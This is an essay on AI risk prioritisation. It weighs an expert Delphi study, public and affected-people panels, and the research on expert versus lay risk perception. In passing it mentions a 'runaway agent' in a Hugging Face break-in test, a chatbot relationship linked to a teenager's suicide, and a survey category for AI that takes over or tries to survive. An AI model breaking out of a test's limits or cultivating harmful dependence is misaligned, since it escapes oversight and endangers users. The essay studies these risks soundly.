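The experts answered the severity questions for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
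|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The top five risks have close averages and heavily overlapping intervals, so their order means very little. The results are stronger evidence that these risks belong near the top than that any one of them comes first.

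Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. Five risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

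The risks that started highest fell the most. The experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or high numbers may simply have had further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. Experts may also have imagined different policies, since "pragmatic mitigations" were described in only one sentence. The researchers kept the description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on numbers nobody could interpret.

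Combining these chances into one figure would be wrong because the risk categories overlap heavily. One AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and arguably under competitive dynamics if a company had rushed the model out. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

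Competitive dynamics is an especially awkward entry, because a race between companies harms people only by making other harms more likely. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A developer can't test for it as easily as it can test whether a model will help with malware.

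A high rank shows that specialists think somebody should deal with a risk, but not that a developer's safety team should, which is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the ranking into a safety framework. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% (power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) come largely from markets and politics. Saeri and colleagues say that technical safeguards on a model can't resolve the structural causes, which they assign to competition policy, labour protection and similar measures. They also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce.

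The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Vulnerability covered how much contact a group has with AI systems and how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred. Users and affected stakeholders got median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers mostly got 3 or 4, because the experts expected them to face lawsuits and regulation rather than direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2.

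The experts agreed most at the extremes. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A few people disagreed with the main finding. One argued that the public isn't extremely vulnerable to false information from AI, because people already get so much of it from other sources that AI can make the problem only so much worse. These scores are specialists' estimates of how other people would fare. Affected people could join the panel only if they also qualified as experts.

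### Why overreliance came both twentieth and eighth

Overreliance, the category that includes emotional dependence, ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the researchers asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick prominent risks from outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

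The first reason is plausible because different groups answered the two questions. Only 111 experts rated the severity of overreliance, while all of them could choose it as a concern. The choices were also spread so thinly that a modest number of people could move a risk several places. The most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% each risk would get if experts chose three at random.

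The second reason seems at least as important. Saeri and colleagues gave the scale ten columns. Five cover injury and death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or nature. The other five cover harmful content, discrimination, rights, democracy and privacy. None covers loneliness, mental illness or the loss of friendships, so an expert who worried about dependence had to express that worry in terms of a harm on the list. One expert who rated the severity of overreliance pointed to lawyers who had filed court papers with invented citations, and guessed that a single case could easily cost $10,000. That example captures a financial harm of trusting AI too much, but not the social harm to someone who stops seeing their family.

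The question about concerns let people use other standards. One expert deliberately passed over risks that governments or engineers would probably fix soon, and chose overreliance because it develops silently and becomes very hard to reverse. OpenAI's fifth criterion treats a slow harm as one that the company can correct later, so the expert and the company disagree about whether anyone will actually correct it.

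The categories also divide up harms close to emotional dependence. One expert who rated loss of human agency cited suicides linked to using AI as a companion or therapist. Another mentioned a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot under competitive dynamics, because competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. Neither comment added to the score for overreliance.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems. Their scale had no column for harm to an AI system, so they told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found confusing. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the issue is unimportant. Overreliance fits the scale better, since a suicide linked to it counts as physical harm, but a milder version of the same warning would make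 sense there too.

### Deaths, dollars and elections on one scale

Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale from two existing ones. Each level has an example for every kind of harm, and experts could use whichever seemed relevant. This makes the examples at each level roughly equivalent in severity, and some of these equivalences are hard to accept.

The scale puts election interference at level 2, "minor", together with nonfatal injuries and financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million. Systematic voter suppression is at level 3, alongside up to 99 casualties. Many people would consider a rigged national election far worse than losing $10,000. The scale also implies a price for a life. One death matches a loss of $1 million at the bottom of level 3, while a million deaths match a loss of $100 billion at the bottom of level 5, or $100,000 a death. These equivalences affect which risks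 an expert calls catastrophic, though nobody on the team proposed them as prices.

The last figure would have been $10,000 a death if the researchers hadn't changed the scale. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then tested the survey on six experts, who talked through their answers aloud. The experts thought the threshold was too low, and some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion but kept the threshold for deaths the same. This left a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but judged that an extra level would make the survey harder without adding much precision.

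Even the higher threshold is easy to reach when losses add up, since $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year. Several participants reasoned this way, and one wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded $20 billion a year. For that expert, a "catastrophic" outcome meant many separate thefts added together and had already begun, while a colleague rating another risk could have been picturing a million deaths. The study's headline figures combine ratings based on both interpretations.

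Saeri and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that examples on the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule across the world may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whatever was easiest to count. They argue that any single scale for 24 risks has to tolerate some imprecision, and recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. A second panel might well produce a more consistent scale, but it would still have to judge how many deaths are equivalent to a harm such as a stolen election.

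The scale also leaves unclear what a harm should be compared with. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole became much richer. Another described a standard estimate of kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Whether using the estimate does harm depends on the alternative, because the same patients might not have had insurance for a better test.

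After Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a related objection online, asking whether the probabilities would be much different if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If not, the experts may have been blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway. The survey's definitions do refer to harm from AI, which partly answers this. But one expert who listed environmental harm as a top concern called it severe already, with AI adding a significant portion, and it's unclear how consistently the experts left out harm that AI doesn't cause. The survey had no equivalent of OpenAI's "net new" criterion to require this.

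### Who chose to answer, and who paid

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other specialists do. They add that experts rated only their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. This could inflate all the scores and also distort the ranking. Because each risk had a different group of raters, some of the difference between environmental harm (34 raters) and transparency (163 raters) may come from who happened to answer. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw the whole list.

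The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Most of the 188 co-authors had taken part as experts, and two list the bank as their affiliation. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The five core researchers declare no competing interests, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. These are good safeguards for the later stages, but they do less to protect the design, which included the columns and thresholds that shaped the ranking so much. Nothing suggests that the bank biased the design, though a sponsor with no stake in the results would have been better.

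### Would forecasters do better?

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk instead of people with a record of accurate predictions. They argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They admit that this choice may make the probabilities less reliable.

Their main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the chances of very large disasters. Specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Much of that difference comes from the definitions, since a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million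 deaths, while the panel's definition required a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The authors also say that their results broadly match those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. As an example, they cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A thousand deaths are far more likely than a million, so if the two sets of numbers were similar, the panel would probably still be more pessimistic.

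The gap between the two groups doesn't show which is more accurate. Specialists may overestimate the dangers they spend their careers on. Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, which helps little with an event that has never happened. Checking both groups' past forecasts against known outcomes is useful, but a good record of predicting test scores a year ahead doesn't guarantee good judgment about rare disasters. The Delphi study's own estimates will be hard to check even in 2030. A 21.5% forecast of catastrophe is consistent with either outcome. Researchers will be able to count deaths, but they may never agree on whether society has lost its shared sense of reality, which is one of the 24 risks.

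A framework's writers can rely on the study's ranking of risks more than on its absolute probabilities. If every expert had doubled every probability of catastrophe, the order of the risks by that measure would be the same, and a developer or regulator could still use it to decide what to examine first. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many systems for managing risk, and MIT Sloan quotes their co-author Neil Thompson comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. But in a footnote the researchers describe the same 10% as a reference level for comparing answers, and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Engineers can base their estimates for a nuclear plant or an aircraft on decades of operating records, but nobody has such records for most of the 24 AI risks.

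## The case for asking the people affected, and what panels have said

The Delphi study relied on specialists to judge how vulnerable other people are to AI risks. Supporters of lay input give three reasons for asking those people directly. First, people who live with an AI system know about harms that tests don't detect. Second, comparing a death with a lost right, or with years of dependence on a chatbot, is a value judgment, and technical skill doesn't give anyone authority over it. Third, people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in whether anyone should take it.

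These reasons call for different panels. To find overlooked harms, a developer should talk to people who have already suffered them or who work alongside the system every day, and it hardly matters whether they resemble the general population. To weigh harms on society's behalf, it needs something closer to a representative sample. If the reason for asking is that people are owed a say, neither kind of panel is enough unless somebody has to act on its conclusions.

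### Harms that tests miss

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They coded each one for the type of harm and for what had gone wrong. The harms clustered around children's dignity, how other people depicted them, and their mental health. They appeared most often alongside failures in how somebody deployed, governed or misused a system, and less often alongside defects in the model. (The coders agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong, so the researchers call that part provisional.)

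Three of their cases show why a test of a model's outputs can miss a harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users could have protected them. In the United States, a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. No single message in such a relationship has to cross a safety threshold, so a test that checks messages one at a time won't detect the danger. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's error was ordinary, but the school's procedure didn't include having a person check the alert before the police responded.

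Lists of AI risks to young people also differ from general ones. *YouthSafe* (2025) identified 91 types of risk in young people's use of generative AI and found that many, including risks to social development, were missing from existing frameworks. It left out financial scams and threats to institutions because the researchers considered them less relevant to young people.

A sceptic could answer that none of this requires a panel. Jiao and colleagues found their pattern in news reports, court filings and regulators' announcements, without interviewing any children. A developer could do the same, probably more cheaply than running a panel. Affected people may also be wrong about causes. A father can describe his son's last months in detail and still not know what would have happened without the chatbot.

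The objection is right about causes, and a panel's report of a harm is best treated as a lead for specialists to investigate. But incident records contain only what reached a journalist, a court or a regulator, and Jiao and colleagues list reporting bias among their study's main weaknesses. A teenager who gradually drops her friends for a chatbot won't appear in any database unless something terrible happens. Somebody probably has to ask the people affected to learn about harms that are slow, private or embarrassing. Panels add much less for harms that make the news.

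### Weighing a death against a lost right

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of AI models. Technical vocabulary makes lists of risks look neutral, but institutions write them for their own purposes and choose "what to name, measure, and address". A company's list, for example, helps it set priorities and comply with regulation. Domino and Weedon argue that words like "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical repairs and leave the underlying value judgments less examined. They see the same problem in early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, which focused on a runaway agent and neglected the human decisions about how to set up the test.

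*AI Harmonics* (2025) contains an unusually clear example of a value judgment inside a technical method. It proposes an index of how heavily harms are concentrated at the severe end of a scale. Without better data, users of the index must first rank groups of people by the severity of their harm. The paper's sample ranking, from least to most severe, is artists, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The paper presents this ranking only as an illustration, which anyone can replace. But somebody still has to decide, for example, whether harm to a government is worse than harm to vulnerable people, and statistical expertise doesn't help with that decision.

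People may also disagree about whether something is a risk at all. *Generative artificial intelligence in health technology assessment* discusses AI use by agencies that decide which treatments are worth paying for. An agency might consider it low-risk to have AI summarise patients' submissions, but patients might object that the summary changes how their experience reaches decision-makers. The authors predict this disagreement but haven't measured it, though it's plausible.

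However, even if specialists have no authority over values, it doesn't follow that a lay panel does. Lay people's priorities may also depend on who words the question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers were looking for messages that would move people to political action, which isn't the same as asking which harm is worst. Still, an organiser who knew those results could bias a panel through their choice of examples.

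Experts' priorities also change with the question, as the Delphi panel's two very different ranks for overreliance showed. Unstable answers are therefore a reason to try several wordings and give people time to argue, not a reason to prefer specialists. As for authority, the usual democratic assumption is that everyone's view counts equally on questions with no experts. That is a good argument against letting specialists alone set the weights, but a weaker one for choosing a panel over a parliament, since a parliament rests on the same assumption.

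Domino and Weedon argue from human rights, an approach that doesn't fit well with any kind of vote. Rights are meant to protect people whose injuries don't concern the majority, and a panel that ranks harms by popularity can outvote those people.

### A claim to a say

In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that when people discuss the chances of AI causing civilisation to collapse, "we need to ask: who decides what chances we take?" He complained that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, with virtually no participation by anyone else, according to Vanguard's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026).

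People who might lose their livelihoods or their lives to a company's product have a claim to influence the company's decisions about that risk, even if a committee of virologists would know more and write a better list of harms. In the same way, a patient may refuse an operation because it is her body, even if the surgeon is right that she needs it.

It's harder to say who has the claim. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, argued that it makes no sense to centre "the most impacted" in response to an extinction threat, because extinction affects everyone as much as possible. If everyone bears the risk, then everyone has the claim, but a panel can't include eight billion people or give each of them a veto.

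For extinction and engineered pandemics, the affected group is the public, and a representative sample or an elected government can speak for it better than any campaign group. But most harms on the longer lists fall unevenly, and some of the people affected can't vote. A thirteen-year-old can't vote anywhere, and a user in Nairobi can't vote in the country where OpenAI is based. Regulators can consult them in other ways. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, consults a standing panel of 8- to 17-year-olds about their lives online to inform its policy (*Children's Online Insights Panel*, 2025). Giving people a say doesn't have to mean giving them a veto, since people often accept rules they voted against if they had a fair part in making them.

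### The 2023 public ranking

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public participation in governing technology, asked Americans what they wanted AI companies to prioritise. Its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning the company agreed to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results. The organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and told them the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories.

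The exercise was a two-week wiki survey. Participants saw pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as companies made AI safe for the public, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also write endings for others to judge. The final pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Each received a priority score that reflected how often it won. These were the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements, slightly shortened.

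| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI models are and how they work; overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking and for detecting hate speech and planned violence, and AI doesn't answer harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
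| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent about what each part does | 63 |
| People don't get overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
| The model just repeats what its user will agree with (possibly a misprint for "doesn't just repeat") | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, like people | 33 |
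| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote about a third of the statements in the pool, including all five of the leading ones. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%.

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score.

| Rank | Category | What it covers | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
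| 1 | Oversight | human control and monitoring of AI | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | whether people grasp how AI behaves | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | regulation, transparency, accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | scams, hacking, disinformation, weapons | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | systems that take over or try to survive | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | monopolies and races between companies | 6 |
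| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | jobs, inequality, democracy, environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | copyright and compliance with the law | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | persuasion, privacy, toxicity, child safety | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | mental and social health | 4 |
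| 14 | Accessibility and who's impacted | who can use AI and who bears its effects | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference | worries about heavy-handed regulation | 3 |

(The last column adds up to 166, so some statements presumably belong to more than one category. The smallest categories contain only three statements, which makes their averages fragile.)

The top three categories were all about how to manage AI, and misuse was the highest-ranked type of harm. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. This is a problem for anyone choosing harms for a framework, because nobody can test a model for a lack of public oversight. The organisers had designed the exercise to find risks to build evaluations for, and they acknowledge that the main concerns went beyond what evaluations could address.

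Their conclusion may also be too strong. The survey made people choose between unlike things, such as adequate regulation and an absence of disinformation. Someone who cares a great deal about harms may have picked regulation because they expected it to deal with disinformation along with everything else.

The survey's statement about emotional dependence on chatbots ranked in the bottom five, even though the top statement mentioned overreliance. Participants who later discussed overreliance were mostly worried that people would stop thinking for themselves or would trust wrong answers. A developer who followed the ranking would therefore have built tests for misplaced trust and left companionship for later. Few people in a general sample in June 2023 could have had much experience of chatbot companions. The boy's death in the Character.AI case drew press coverage in 2024, and the same survey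 might come out differently now. Still, the 2023 result counts against assuming that lay people will spot the harms specialists overlook.

Six participants then met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had chosen them from the first few volunteers after short conversations. One woman, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has stopped people from memorising routes. She feared that AI would similarly stop people from thinking critically and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant worried that AI would come to make better decisions than people do, and that once governments relied on it, people would lose control over their own lives. A man who had thought he could teach a chatbot by talking to it learned during the process that it generally doesn't learn from its conversations with him. He wished this information were easier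 to find.

The organisers learned reasons from these conversations that they couldn't get from the scores. They recommended, among other things, that companies build evaluations for overreliance, monitor the effects of their models after release and share data on how people use them.

### What the organisers had already decided

The Citizens Foundation, which runs the survey platform, says in *AI Risk Prioritization* that the public expanded an expert agenda rather than just validating it. The success of the participants' own statements supports this, but the organisers had limited how far anyone could expand the agenda. They wrote two-thirds of the statements and designed theirs to correspond to possible evaluations. They also set rules in advance for removing statements. Most of the rules were routine and covered duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant comments, but one excluded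 anything the organisers could not act on. Their example was a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

Leaving out proposals to stop building AI made sense for a survey meant to guide evaluations, since no evaluation could test them. But the survey asked about making AI safe for the public, and not building it is one possible answer. Participants couldn't vote for that answer, so the results don't show how popular it was.

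The wording of the statements mattered too. "Sufficient" regulation scored 66, while regulating AI like nuclear weapons scored 35. It's hard to vote against sufficient regulation, because anyone who thinks a rule goes too far can call it more than sufficient. It's also hard to vote against wanting AI to help people and not hurt them. The participants' statements may have done well partly because they were broad, while the organisers' statements had to be narrow enough to suggest a test. So the survey shows that Americans rejected an AI free-for-all, but it shows much less about how strict they wanted the rules to be.

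Finally, the sample represented American adults, few of whom are likely to have suffered serious harm from a chatbot only seven months after ChatGPT appeared. One visually impaired participant wrote that they relied heavily on AI and wanted companies to develop it responsibly. In a sample of 1,000, that person's votes could barely affect the score for accessibility, which came fourteenth. A Tech Policy Press essay on starting with the most affected people makes a similar criticism of the large forums that Meta has run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. One of these forums asked whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Such exercises reach thousands of people, but their answers are often abstract, and the opinions of participants with little at stake can dilute the concerns of the people most affected.

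### Asking people to name harms themselves

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans online without giving them a list of harms. The researchers recruited equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups, so the sample was diverse but did not mirror the population.

Participants read about an AI system much like today's chatbots and a far more capable one from five to ten years in the future. They suggested uses for both and picked the one they thought AI would change most. They then described the harm that could follow if people misused AI for that task or if the AI did it badly, and rated how serious each harm would be. Next they considered the harms and benefits of never developing this use of AI. Finally, they said whether it should be developed. The survey took about 25 minutes. The researchers sorted 80 people's answers by hand and used GPT-4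 to sort the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and human coders was moderate to substantial.

When considering misuse, 35% of participants described social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health, 33% described economic harm, and about 6% mentioned extinction. When they considered AI performing badly, the most common answers were economic harm (34%) and physical harm (30%). Social isolation, the code closest to emotional dependence, appeared in only 2% of answers about misuse and 4% of those about poor performance, so this group also gave it little attention.

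Mun and colleagues compared these answers with experts' lists and found that many themes overlapped. Participants added some harms or described them in more detail, including loss of trust in institutions (such as a patient who stops believing doctors after an AI misdiagnosis) and stalled progress. They rarely mentioned environmental harm or the treatment of workers who label data, which the experts had covered.

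The study is much more useful for collecting harms than for ranking them. Each participant rated harms from a use of AI they had chosen themselves, so the ratings aren't directly comparable. Reduced progress had the highest average severity of any theme, 7.5 on an eight-point scale in the misuse question, but only about six people had raised it.

The researchers' most useful finding is probably that the best predictor of whether people thought a use of AI should be developed was how much harm they expected from not developing it. How much harm they expected from developing it had no statistically clear effect on that yes-or-no answer. A safety framework normally covers only the harms of building and releasing a system, so a developer who asks people to rank those harms doesn't learn what harms they expect from not building it.

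Particip-AI also gives some idea of how much opposition to AI the Collective Intelligence Project's removal rule may have hidden. About 14% of participants said that AI like today's should not exist, and 17% said nobody should develop the use they had picked. The samples differ, so the figures don't transfer exactly, but opposition to AI as such is clearly too common for organisers to treat as noise.

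### A year with radiotherapy staff

Unlike those two surveys, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) recruited people because an AI system had affected them. It studied hospital staff who worked with RadPlan, an AI system for radiotherapy. During RadPlan's first 12 months of use, the researchers held five workshops and 24 interviews. The workshops included radiation oncologists, physicists, dosimetrists (who work out radiation doses) and hospital administrators. They took place early, midway and late in the year so that the researchers could see how opinions changed.

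Staff were optimistic at first but later said their expertise was gradually eroding, and by the fourth workshop they were raising concerns about their professional identity more openly. The researchers call the early stage of this harm "asymptomatic" because skills can weaken for some time before anything visibly goes wrong. Ideas from the workshops included regular drills in which staff plan treatment with the AI switched off, a short written reason whenever someone overrides it on a high-risk case, and a list of fragile tasks that the hospital should never automate.

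A developer would struggle to find this harm by testing the model, because the model may be working perfectly, and an incident database would probably miss it too. But the study only partly supports the claim that affected people know about harms that tests miss. If the researchers had held only the first workshop, they would have heard mostly optimism. Staff came to recognise the harm over a year, as researchers repeatedly asked them about it. They were also radiotherapy specialists, so the study doesn't show that a panel of patients would have noticed the harm.

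Most panels have much less time. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four groups examined AI harms to queer communities. Each group received a scenario and a worksheet, spent 30 minutes classifying harms at each stage of a system's life and suggesting remedies, then took 10 minutes to prepare a summary for the others. The organisers accept that half an hour limited the depth. The format suits their aim of collecting harms that participants already recognised from experience, but it probably wouldn't reveal a harm that people are only beginning to notice.

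Other researchers write the harms first and ask affected people to check them. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers in ten kinds of job judged the researchers' scenarios about AI agents at work to be plausible. This kind of check can catch unrealistic scenarios but is less likely to reveal missing ones.

Affected people may also not attend. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes a series of workshops on fairness in AI. One event attracted 14 AI practitioners, but another attracted few of the young people the organisers had hoped to hear from.

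### Consultation without power

Suppose a company commissions a public survey and then publishes the list of harms it would have written anyway. It can still tell regulators and journalists that it consulted the public, and anyone who criticises the list seems to be arguing with the public as well as the company. The participants have lent their approval to a decision they did not influence, and the company may be in a stronger position than if it had asked nobody.

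Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, describe this as part of a wider problem in which institutions favor technical expertise and reduce everyone else to "symbolic consultation". They propose giving people more power as the risk rises. Public comments would be enough for low-risk uses of AI, citizen panels would discuss medium-risk uses, and stakeholder groups would have formal authority over high-risk uses, including a veto. They admit that it's unclear how to choose legitimate representatives of a community or how to make a powerful AI company comply.

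The 2023 ranking is at least partly open to the charge. OpenAI promised to listen and reply, but not to change anything. It agreed in its response that overreliance needed better evaluation, but the first version of its Preparedness Framework, released about two months after the report, did not track overreliance. This doesn't prove bad faith. The organisers had asked for evaluations, not for a place in a framework about catastrophes, and they published their data and methods so that outsiders could judge the result. But OpenAI's list of tracked categories might have been the same if it had ignored the survey.

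Affected people can also lose influence under rules that look fair. *Setting Australian research priorities for child mental health clinical trials*, a Delphi study outside AI, used one panel of professionals and another of people with lived experience, and an item became a priority only if both panels endorsed it. The lived-experience panel endorsed 36.3% of the items and the professionals 19.4%. Sixty-seven items that the lived-experience panel endorsed failed because the professionals did not endorse them, while only one item endorsed by the professionals failed for lack of endorsement from the lived-experience panel. One of the 67, which called for trials that prioritise the voice of lived experience, had the support of every member of the lived-experience panel.

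Both panels had the same veto, but the professionals said no more often than the patients and parents, so they prevailed in nearly all the disagreements about what to include. The two panels' levels of support for the 391 items were still fairly similar overall (a correlation of 0.66).

How serious the charge is depends on the panel's purpose. Participants don't need a veto to help discover harms. The radiotherapy staff helped by identifying the loss of skills, provided that somebody then investigated it. But if the panel is meant to honour people's claim to a say, advice that a company may ignore isn't enough. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reports that even methods that include users in testing tend to stop at detecting harms, and that few let affected people shape what happens afterwards.

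A panel with binding power would be unaccountable. If a thousand people recruited for a fortnight voted to leave a harm off the list and it later killed people, no one could remove them from office or ask them to explain. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended the more modest step of having organisers tie public input to an actual decision. A company could do this by naming the decision before the survey begins and afterwards publishing its reasons for each recommendation it rejects. Participants would still have no veto, but the company could no longer ignore their recommendations and claim their support for the list.

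## Why experts and the public rank harms differently

A company that promises to respond to a panel's recommendations has to decide what to do when its specialists disagree with the panel. If the panel's members lacked information, the company can brief them and ask again. If they knew the facts but cared more about some harms than the specialists did, their lack of technical training is no reason to overrule them. If they still believe something false after a fair briefing, following their recommendations could mean leaving a deadlier harm untested.

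Psychologists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about why experts and the public rank harms differently, mostly over nuclear power and toxic chemicals. The evidence on AI is newer and more limited, and it suggests that the reason varies by harm. For example, experts and the public seem to agree on how bad it would be if AI made people lonely, but disagree on whether it will.

### Nuclear power and X-rays

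In a study that Ann Marie Flynn describes, 40 members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and 15 national experts on risk assessment ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members put nuclear power first, while the experts put it twentieth. With X-rays it was the other way round, since the experts ranked them seventh and the League members 22nd. The League members therefore weren't just more fearful in general. (Forty members of a civic group are also a poor stand-in for the public.)

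In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that experts' ratings of a hazard closely followed its estimated deaths per year. Lay people could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings depended more on other things. They rated a hazard as riskier if they dreaded it, if it was unfamiliar, if the people exposed couldn't control it, if it might kill many people at once, or if some people bore the danger while others got the benefits. Nuclear power scored badly on almost all of these, whereas X-rays are familiar, and patients usually agree to them and benefit from them.

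Some of these considerations look like reasonable values. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year, one at a time, and all of them chose to take the risk. Another has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people in a town that never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from it. Both come to 100 expected deaths a year, and someone who would rather protect the town hasn't miscalculated. But someone who thinks the town faces 1,000 expected deaths a year is factually wrong, perhaps because of dread. If both people only rate the town's risk as "high", a researcher can't tell which of them made the error.

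Unfamiliarity is harder to defend as a reason to rank a harm higher, because being new doesn't make a hazard worse. But people can reasonably be wary of a technology whose effects nobody has had time to observe.

According to Slovic's *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012), most radiation experts still rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public did, and medical X-rays and radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) as more risky. Slovic attributed this gap to several factors, including whether people trust those who manage a technology and whether they personally benefit from it. He also thought that comparing nuclear risks with other risks could reduce people's fears, so a lack of knowledge probably plays some part.

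### When the EPA ranked its own problems

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its staff to compare 31 environmental problems, according to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*. The staff considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as acid rain wearing away statues. They published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

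The staff rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and abandoned hazardous waste sites as relatively low. Opinion polls, by contrast, found the public highly concerned about chemical waste, water pollution and accidents at chemical plants, moderately concerned about oil spills and pesticides, and not very concerned about indoor air pollution or global warming. The staff concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk.

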